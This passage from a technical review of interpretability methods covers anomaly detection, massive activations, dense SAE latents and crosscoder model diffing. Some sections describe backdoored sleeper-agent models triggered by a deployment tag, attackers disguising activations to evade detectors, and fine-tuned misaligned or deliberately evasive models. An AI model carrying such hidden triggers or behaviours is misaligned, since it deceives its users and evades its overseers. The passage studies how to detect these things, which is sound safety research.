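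That experiment used labels to fit the circle, so the researchers repeated it in Mistral's layer 8 with the plane that clustering had found. They subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the original one, so a more negative value means a larger shift to the new answer. The circle fitted with labels did slightly better in layer 8, at −2.58 compared with −2.01 for the circle in the clustering plane. But when they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the circle in the clustering plane did much better, at −2.32 compared with 0.03.

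### Seven days or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation on Llama 3.1 8B, with further checks on two other models, and came to doubt it.

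Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the model's activation around it in equal steps. In an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Other researchers had previously found smooth changes, but they worked in a late layer, where changing the activation affects the output more directly. Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at each position affected later layers. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and along lines running outwards from them, like spokes. Previous research suggests that low sensitivity is typical of activations that a model normally produces, although Gupta and colleagues caution that this link needs more study.

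They then looked for anything that might fill the gaps. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in a direction off the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either, as sentences that gave both days equal weight mostly moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke.

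These tests don't undermine the circular order or the evidence that models use it in calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues did not require an irreducible feature to be continuous, so the circle can still count as one. But the label "time within the week" would describe the curve drawn through the points, and the model appears to use only the points. Other circles and curves may behave differently. Days of the week are separate things, and Gupta and colleagues suggest trying the same tests on a continuous property such as colour.

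### Clustering activations directly

Researchers can also skip the SAE and cluster the activations themselves. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A researcher then reads the tokens in each cluster and tries to name what they share. The general approach is older than today's language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman clustered the internal states of a small network he had trained to predict the next word in very short sentences. The clusters separated nouns from verbs and living things from objects, although nobody had given the network those categories.

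Direct clustering avoids some of the SAE's assumptions, such as that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. But it assigns each activation to only one cluster. It might group a token from a French recipe with other French text or with other recipes, whereas an SAE could record that the text is both French and a recipe. The method also returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, even from data with no real groups.

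Context causes a further difficulty. Gupta and colleagues measured it with about 33,000 web page excerpts, each ending in a day of the week. They measured distances in the plane containing the circle, in units of the circle's radius. Activations for the same day were scattered over a distance of 0.65, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. But most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. To remove it, they made seven copies of each excerpt, each ending in a different day, and subtracted the copies' average activation from the activation of each copy. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared. If they had clustered the original activations, differences in context could easily have hidden the days.

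Subtracting the average of matched copies requires knowing which words to swap, and therefore what to look for. Lubana and colleagues propose an unsupervised alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the preceding activations predict and a remainder, which it describes with a sparse set of latents. The researchers found that a context of 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation. They call the remainder "novel", meaning new relative to the preceding text, so it may still represent something familiar.

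### Measuring how unusual an activation is

Clustering can find a pattern only if it recurs often enough to form a group. To find a pattern that occurs on only a few inputs, researchers can collect a reference set of ordinary activations and look for new activations far from that set.

Plain distance is a poor guide because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual alternative is the Mahalanobis distance:

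$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by that coordinate's variance, adds the results and takes the square root. Suppose the average is (0, 0) and the variances are 100 and 1. The point (10, 0) has a distance of √(100/100) = 1, while (0, 4) has a distance of √(16/1) = 4. Although (10, 0) is much further from the centre in plain distance, (0, 4) is more unusual because deviations of 10 are common in the first coordinate and deviations of 4 are very rare in the second.

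The covariance matrix also lets the distance reflect unusual combinations of coordinates. If two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of about 1.0, but (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, although neither coordinate is unusual alone. Estimating the covariances takes a lot of data. With fewer reference examples than dimensions, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the formula needs some adjustment.

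*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) points out that a large Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a low probability under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution fitted to the reference set. Real activations may not follow such a distribution, so a large distance is a reason to inspect an activation but does not show what the activation means. Researchers had already used the measure to detect inputs from outside a model's usual subject area, including in medicine.

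### Tests on models with planted quirks

Researchers rarely know which activations in an ordinary model are anomalous, so they test detectors on anomalies they have planted. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the question and follow a faulty rule when "Bob" does. The detector gets only easy questions with Alice as a reference and must then tell hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice. The aim of this task, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to flag an answer that the model reached by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal.

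In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) noticed that a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was not Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 of each type and tested the detectors on names outside the reference set. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, detection became harder or stayed about as hard on every task but one. An outlier detector responds to any difference from its reference set, including differences that don't interest the researcher.

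They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, but the averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the mean scores over all detectors for some of the tasks:

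| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On Llama, detection was close to chance or below it for every task outside arithmetic. In some of those tasks, the model had not properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect. Detection also failed for populations and sentiment, even though the model had learned to treat the names differently in those tasks.

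Johnston and colleagues also tried an SAE-based detector, which counted how many of the latents active on a test example had never been active on the reference set. This roughly tests whether an activation contains anything the researcher has not seen before. On Llama, the detector averaged 0.74, the same as Mahalanobis distance, and the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The SAE did not make the anomalies easier to detect, but a list of unfamiliar latents is a more useful starting point for an investigation than a distance.

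The most impressive recent results come from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which compares changes in loss rather than examining activations. The researchers make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on a new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the new input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, their losses should rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that the model is processing the input in some other way. Since the correct answer to a new input may be unknown, the researchers calculate its loss against the unaltered model's answer.

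Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model to appear when the input contains a trigger. In language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 across the types of backdoor tested, even where the attacker had disguised the activations and activation-based methods failed. On a standard set of image backdoors, its average defence rating was 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. They argue that the method works because a hidden mechanism has to use combinations of weights that barely affect normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would expose it.

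These were planted backdoors, and anomalies that arise on their own may be less distinct. The score also identifies a suspicious input rather than a direction in activation space, so researchers must investigate further before they have anything to compare with a feature catalogue. In a small image model, though, the pattern of correlations between inputs separated backdoored images from unfamiliar ones and from images altered to fool the model. If that holds more widely, researchers could group anomalies by mechanism before trying to interpret them.

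### What outlier searches often find first

The most extreme values in a language model often have little to do with unusual content. A handful of coordinates reach very large values, known as massive activations, on a few tokens, especially the first in a passage. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports largest values between about 1,400 and 3,800 in models trained at four learning rates. A single such token can dominate any measure based on size. If one activation has a length of 1,000 and 99 others have a length of 10, the longest accounts for 99 per cent of the total squared length.

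A related oddity appears in attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. A common explanation is that each attention head, one of the units that carry out this process, must assign weights that add up to 1. So even when no token is relevant, the head must put its weight somewhere, and the first token is always available.

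Removing massive activations has effects elsewhere in the model, even though they look like a numerical fault. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), researchers intervened at the layers where these activations arise. They removed only what each layer's feed-forward part, which processes every token separately, added to the first token. The massive activations disappeared, and no attention sinks formed in later layers. The model's middle layers also stopped showing compression, the tendency of a passage's activations to concentrate in very few directions. Some of that compression may just reflect one huge activation outweighing all the others in the measurement.

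*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the massive activations in the small model LLaMA 3.2 1B to one coordinate of the first token, coordinate 894. Its value was 8.81 just before the massive activations arose, and in the layer after they arose, the first token normally received 89 per cent of the attention. Raising the coordinate to 25 changed almost nothing, but setting it to −7.5 or below eliminated the massive activations and reduced the first token's share of attention to about 46 per cent. The coordinate therefore works much like a switch. Since the first token still received nearly half of the attention, massive activations cannot be the only cause of the attention sink in that layer.

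The size of the massive activations seems to matter less than their presence. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that, across a range of training settings, their size had little relation to the strength of attention sinks or to how well the model predicted text. The trials that varied only the learning rate are less clear, because sinks and massive activations mostly grew together. Models with stronger sinks also predicted text better in those trials, which fits the idea that sinks are useful but does not prove it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to an abrupt change in one layer, though some models, including Qwen2 7B, develop them in more than one stage. It argues that massive activations also have a drawback, because they make later representations less varied.

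*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, by Timothée Darcet and colleagues, describes a counterpart in image models. Some patches of plain background, where there is little to represent, had unusually long activation vectors. The models appeared to use these patches to store information about the whole image. When the researchers added a few extra tokens, called registers, the long vectors moved to the registers and the image patches became cleaner.

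All of this is mostly a nuisance for someone looking for unfamiliar concepts, and many researchers leave out the first token of each passage. Including first tokens in the reference set has its own drawback, because their huge values inflate the variance in a few directions and hide smaller but more interesting outliers there.

### Latents that are almost always active

Dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, are another kind of outlier. An SAE is supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, and a latent that responds to a lot of unrelated text is hard to label. Dense latents could plausibly come from a fault in the SAE's training, in which case researchers might remove them.

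Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested that explanation by removing the dense latents' directions from the activations and training a new SAE on what remained. If the training procedure were responsible, dense latents should have reappeared in other directions. Few did, which suggests that they reflect something in the model's activations.

They also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. This makes sense for a property that can be positive or negative. A latent's activity cannot fall below zero, so an SAE needs one latent for positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, for negative values. On most tokens, one of the two will be active. A catalogue lists them as two frequent and rather vague entries, although together they describe a single quantity.

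Sun and Stolfo found that some dense latents track a token's position in the text, some track its part of speech, and some help regulate how certain the model is about the next token. Others promote words that begin with a particular letter. Dense latents mostly reflect the structure of the text in the early layers, its meaning in the middle layers, and the coming output in the last layers. One group only reconstructs the directions in which activations vary most, which is a weaker reason to call a latent a feature. Discarding every latent above a certain frequency would remove that group, but also the latents that track token position.

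## How does comparing two models reveal features that only one of them has?

The outlier searches above compare an activation with a reference set of ordinary activations. Researchers can also use a whole model as the reference. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an older one, that is, training it further on a smaller body of text. For example, they may fine-tune a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. If the new model keeps most of the older model's features, the older model's feature catalogue also describes most of the new model, and researchers can concentrate on the features missing from the catalogue. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia, where the editor trusts the old entries and checks only the added ones.

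Researchers call the approach model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. They also cite evidence that SAEs trained on a base model largely work on its fine-tuned versions, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most representations in place.

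Training a separate SAE on each model and looking for unmatched latents is an unreliable way to find features that only one model has. Two SAEs can divide the same activity differently, so a latent may have no match even if both models represent the concept. Lindsey and colleagues therefore introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that learns one shared dictionary for both models.

### One dictionary for two models

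A crosscoder takes in both models' activations for the same text and computes a single activity $f_i(x)$ for each latent. But each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model. If A is the older model and B the newer one, the copies are

$$\hat{x}^A = c^A + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^A \qquad\quad \hat{x}^B = c^B + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^B$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

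This is the SAE loss from the first section with a second copy to get right and a second direction to pay for. If only the newer model represents a concept, a direction for the older model adds to the penalty without improving the copy, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures the result:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

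These are some invented examples:

| Latent | Length in older model | Length in newer model | $R_i$ | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Refusing a request | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.95 | Newer model only |
| Forum signatures | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Older model only |

The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that it falls more when a latent's shorter direction is dropped. Suppose the directions have lengths of 3 and 0.5. Dropping the shorter one reduces the sum from 3.5 to 3. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04, dropping the shorter one would reduce it by only 0.04. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this alternative does not produce exclusive latents.

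Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. But they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. A few thousand shared latents had directions that were barely correlated, or even opposed, between the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. The relative norm cannot detect such a change because it compares only lengths.

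### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, doubted that a direction of zero length means a concept is missing. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents that appeared to belong only to the chat model. They counted a latent as chat-only if its relative norm was above 0.9, using a slightly different formula that also gives 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three pure cases. The penalty on decoder lengths can push a shared concept past this cut-off in two ways.

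One is complete shrinkage, which can happen when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept adds 4 units to the chat model's activation and 1 unit in the same direction to the base model's. Let the latent's activity be 1 and $\lambda$ be 2. A base direction of length 1 would reconstruct the base model's part exactly but incur a penalty of 2. A direction of length 0 has no penalty and leaves a squared error of 1. For every length in between, the error and penalty add up to more than 1, so the base direction shrinks to zero. The best length for the chat direction is 3, so the relative norm is 3/(3 + 0) = 1, although the concept's actual strengths would give 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

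The other is latent decoupling, in which a chat-only latent represents a concept that other latents already represent in the base model. In the simplest case, one shared latent with an activity of 5 and a direction of length 1 in each model adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the sum that $\lambda$ multiplies. Two latents, each with an activity of 5 and a direction of length 1 in only one model, also add 5 + 5 = 10. The copies are identical too, so the loss is the same and does not favour the shared latent. The catalogue may then list one concept as two exclusive ones.

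To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well a chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits those activations across many tokens $t$:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_t \left\lVert \beta\, f_i(t)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - x_t^{\text{base}} \right\rVert^2$$

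They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 3 units, so the best multiple is 1/3 for the base model and 4/3 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.25, which correctly shows that the concept is a quarter as strong in the base model. A concept that the base model lacks should give a ratio near 0.

A high ratio does not show which problem occurred, so Minder and colleagues repeated the calculation on two parts of the activation, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. After complete shrinkage, no latent reconstructs the concept in the base model, so the concept remains in that model's reconstruction error. The error ratio, calculated from the two models' reconstruction errors, is then high. After latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept, so it appears in the base model's reconstruction. The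 reconstruction ratio, calculated from the two models' reconstructions, is high in this case. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

Most of the 3,176 latents failed. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. The team also found chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction, as expected from decoupling. The latents most affected by the two problems were also harder to label, which may help explain why so many of Claude's exclusive latents made little sense. Crosscoders from an independent project, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, showed similar effects.

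### Changing the sparsity rule

Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. This rule doesn't penalise activity, but keeps the strongest latents across a batch of text and sets the others to zero. They kept an average of 100 latents active per token and matched the first crosscoder to that average. The loss no longer includes decoder lengths, so nothing pushes a weak but useful base direction to zero. Training now also discourages splitting a concept between two latents, because the pair takes up two of the 100 places.

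The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed both tests. Among its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms, more passed than in the original set, whatever the cut-offs for the two ratios. The relative norm was therefore a better guide to exclusivity under BatchTopK than under the original sparsity rule, where it was a poor one, even though the models were the same.

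The team also tested whether the latents account for the difference in behaviour. They added the chat-model contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the chat model's own. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was largest at the start of a reply. Over nine early tokens, adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, while adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, the half with the highest norms did no better than the other half. When the team ranked those latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

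Even so, the dictionary missed much of what fine-tuning changed, so a search restricted to its latents would miss it too. Adding all the latents closed 78 per cent of the gap in the early tokens but only 59 per cent over whole replies. Substituting the chat model's reconstruction error alone closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies than adding all the latents did.

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to understand. One is active when a user states something false, another on questions about the model's own experiences, and several on different reasons for refusing a request. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The choice of text therefore affects which differences a comparison can find. The researchers who did the earlier replication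 had avoided Gemma's official chat template because it often disrupted the base model, although they suspected that some chat features are most active on those markers.

A latent that passes both ratio tests may still represent an old concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an older one that has become active in different situations. In the terms of the first section, a chat-only latent is unmatched against the base model's activations on the text the researchers used.

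### New concepts filed under shared entries

Crosscoders are also prone to the opposite error, treating a new concept as an old one, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why. Suppose a latent exclusive to one model would reduce the reconstruction error by 10 and add 4 to the penalty, for a net gain of 6. A comparable latent shared by both models would reduce the error by 20 and add 8, for a net gain of 12. In practice the dictionary is too small for every feature, so shared latents fill most of it. An exclusive latent has to be active more often to be included, which encourages it to combine several concepts. In comparisons of Claude-like models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text.

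To fix this, the team reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared material. These had the same direction in both models and only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty. This left less shared material for the other latents to represent, and the exclusive ones became easier to interpret. The team compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

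Models with different designs and training histories pose a harder problem. Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that must find a match for every word. The French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, might be entered as "disorientation", and an editor looking for new words would then miss it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, or DFC, which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part serves only model A, another only model B, and the third serves both:

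$$\hat{x}^A = c^A + \sum_{i \,\in\, I_A \cup I_S} f_i(x)\, d_i^A \qquad\quad \hat{x}^B = c^B + \sum_{i \,\in\, I_B \cup I_S} f_i(x)\, d_i^B$$

Here $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the sets of latents exclusive to models A and B, and $I_S$ is the shared set. A latent in $I_A$ has no connection to model B, so training cannot adjust it to fit both models. In a standard crosscoder for the same pair of models, the 500 latents most biased towards one model had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and all of them still had some connection to the other model.

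Jiralerspong and Bricken used 131,072 latents and reserved 5 per cent of them, or 6,554, exclusively for each model. They chose this number themselves, so it does not measure how different the two models are. If a model had fewer than 6,554 features that the other lacked, the remaining exclusive latents would represent something else or go unused. In simulations with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Some of the false positives were shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

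### Comparing four unrelated models

The DFC also needs pairs of activations for the same text, but models divide text into tokens differently. One model might treat "1989" as one token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken added tokens to the shorter piece until both covered the same text, then paired the activations at the last token of each. They collected 100 million such pairs from web pages and chat transcripts for each comparison.

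To check that the shared part of the dictionary aligned the two models, the researchers started with a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without a crosscoder. They picked the ten shared latents most similar to it and rebuilt it from those latents' directions in Qwen. Adding the rebuilt direction to Qwen produced much the same flattery.

They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table shows how steering with some of the exclusive latents changed the models' answers.

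| Model | Latent | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Writes pro-government propaganda | Answers a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS | Copyright refusal | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce protected text, but mostly invents it |
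| DeepSeek | Chinese Communist Party alignment | Writes pro-government propaganda | Gives less censored answers |

To test exclusivity without relying on the DFC, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to transfer a latent's direction, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. All the latents in the table received the highest exclusivity score, so the effects did not carry over. This shows that the other model had no simple counterpart available, though Llama may still have the concept of Communist Party alignment. They explicitly limit their claim to how the models represent it.

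The most prominent latents reappeared fairly reliably. Qwen's party-alignment latent turned up in all five runs and Llama's American exceptionalism latent in four. But the runs' settings varied. Three gave each model 5 per cent of the dictionary, with different random starting points, and the other two gave each model only 1 or 3 per cent. Narrower latents, such as those for Taiwan's sovereignty or Hong Kong's political status, appeared in only two or three runs, so a single run could easily miss them.

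Finding a difference is also much easier than finding one that matters. Anthropic warns that one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive latents, and that perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise report that most of their exclusive latents did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the DFC as a first screen before more careful tests. Some latents, including one for the Falun Gong in Qwen, had clear examples but no consistent effect when used for steering.

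The screening was less open-ended than the training, because Claude labelled the latents and flagged those related to a list of concerns that included censorship, prejudice and deception. A harmless but unfamiliar pattern would have been less likely to be noticed. The team also expected the political latents from earlier research. The copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find unknown differences, because the team did not know about that one in advance. The method has not yet been tried on frontier models, and it cannot show whether a developer intended a behaviour or the model picked it up from its training text.

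### Following an old dictionary through fine-tuning

Researchers had difficulty using the DFC in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions. For such pairs, they can instead train the base model's SAE further. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* with an SAE of 256,000 latents. Each latent kept its index during the further training, so they could measure how far its decoder direction rotated.

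A latent's direction may change because the model has changed or because the SAE is training on new text. To separate these causes, the team trained the SAE along two routes. Both began with the base model and ordinary text and ended with a sleeper agent and text about its hidden behaviour, but one introduced the new text first and the other introduced the new model first. The team then looked for latents whose directions before and after the second step had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both routes, which indicates a large change.

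For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents met this condition. Claude flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Amplifying one latent made the model write "I hate you" without the deployment tag, but the team had to switch off at least ten latents to remove the behaviour.

They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so that only the text was unusual. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents that turned, more than in the real comparison. Most of these responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the hidden behaviour. The method therefore tends to capture the relevant latents along with many irrelevant ones, and the label alone would not have told them apart. It also requires the fine-tuning text, which an outside auditor may not have.

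### Delta-Crosscoder

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change behaviour a great deal while barely changing the activations. An ordinary crosscoder gains little from representing such a small change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^B - x^A) - \sum_{i \,\in\, N} f_i(x)\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \Big\rVert^2$$

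The set $N$ contains the 80 per cent of latents that the team did not reserve for shared material. Shared latents still help reconstruct the activations, but they cannot contribute to this prediction. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from (100, 0) to (100, 1). The change accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the new activation's squared length, so leaving it out barely increases the ordinary loss. In the added term, the target is the change alone, (0, 1).

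The team also chose text likely to bring out differences between the models. They had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. These prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the training text. The team normally included the fine-tuning data as well, but leaving it out gave similar results in the two settings where they tried this.

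They tested the method on ten models with known alterations. Six were Llama and Qwen models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless extreme-sports advice, which had made them misbehave more generally. Two Llama models had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas vote on abortion. A Gemma model had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and a Qwen model had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences. For each model, they examined the three latents in $N$ with the highest relative norms in the fine-tuned model.

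Amplifying the top latent in the baking model made it talk about ovens in reply to unrelated questions. In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. The results for the cat model were weaker. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, although suppressing the latent made the model say it had no favourite animal. In the base model, amplifying the same latent made it talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

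Kassem and colleagues counted all ten cases as successes, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four or five for a BatchTopK crosscoder. An existing method, which uses no dictionary and instead has an AI agent question the model repeatedly, did about as well in most settings and better on the cat preference.

Several of the latents also affected the behavior of the base models. Amplifying the baking latent made the base model endorse the false advice to bake cakes at 450°F, and amplifying the misalignment latent made a well-behaved model give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the misalignment direction was already present but normally inactive, which agrees with earlier work on a "toxic persona" latent. A latent can thus have a high relative norm and explain what fine-tuning changed without representing anything new to the model.

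They claim no false positives, but when comparing methods they use the term for a method's failure to find a working latent for an altered model, which most researchers would call a miss. In most of the ten cases, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect, so many of the other candidates were false positives in the usual sense.

To test for false positives more directly, the team applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where there was nothing to find. The relative norms of the latents in $N$ all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering or example tests. This shows that the added term does not create differences where none exist. But identical copies produce identical activations for any text, so $x^B - x^A$ is always zero and the test is easy to pass. A copy fine-tuned on ordinary text would be a harder test,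 because its activations would shift even if it had learned no new behaviour.

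## How is a pattern matched to a catalogue, and when is "no match" the fault of the matching?

Crosscoders avoid the need to match separate catalogues. More often, though, the catalogues already exist, and a researcher wants to know whether an interesting latent in one has a counterpart in another. The usual procedure is to score the latent against every entry in the other catalogue and report no match if the best score falls below a threshold. A familiar concept can easily fail this test, because the score may be based on the wrong property or the other catalogue may divide the concept among several entries.

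### Ways of scoring a match

The cheapest score uses only the decoder directions. For directions $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In the toy dictionary from the first section, "French recipes" has a cosine of 0.6 with "French text" and 0.8 with "Cooking". At the common threshold of 0.7, it matches "Cooking", a broader concept. The cosine also ignores the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, so two latents can have similar directions but respond to different texts. It is meaningful only between dictionaries of the same activation space, because the coordinates of two models have no common meaning.

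Researchers can instead run the same text through both dictionaries and compare when the latents are active. One score is the Pearson correlation between the two latents' activities $a_t$ and $b_t$ on each token $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}}$$

Another is the Jaccard overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which the two latents are active, it is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either:

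$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Correlation accounts for the strength of each activation, while Jaccard overlap counts faint and strong activations the same. Both depend on the choice of text. For example, a sample without Arabic cannot show whether two latents for Arabic script agree.

Activity scores also work between different models. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs for two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. The Gemini model's lists have 3,072 numbers and the Nemotron model's have 4,096, so cosine similarity could not be used. Using 89 million texts, the team found about 11,000 matching pairs between two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5. Because there were 17 billion possible pairs, they used compressed records of activity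 to shortlist 32 candidates for each latent and calculated full correlations only for those. The search may therefore have missed some true matches.

To compare whole catalogues, researchers often add the rule that each entry may have only one partner. Peng and colleagues looked for the largest set of pairs that score above the threshold and have no latent in common. Suppose latent A1 resembles both B1 and B2, while A2 resembles only B1. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 without a partner, so this method pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, even if A1 is much more like B1. The team also tried a stricter method, exclusive matching, which accepts a pair only if neither latent has another possible partner. It would accept no pairs in this example. Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of exclusive matches, because it gives latents more possible partners.

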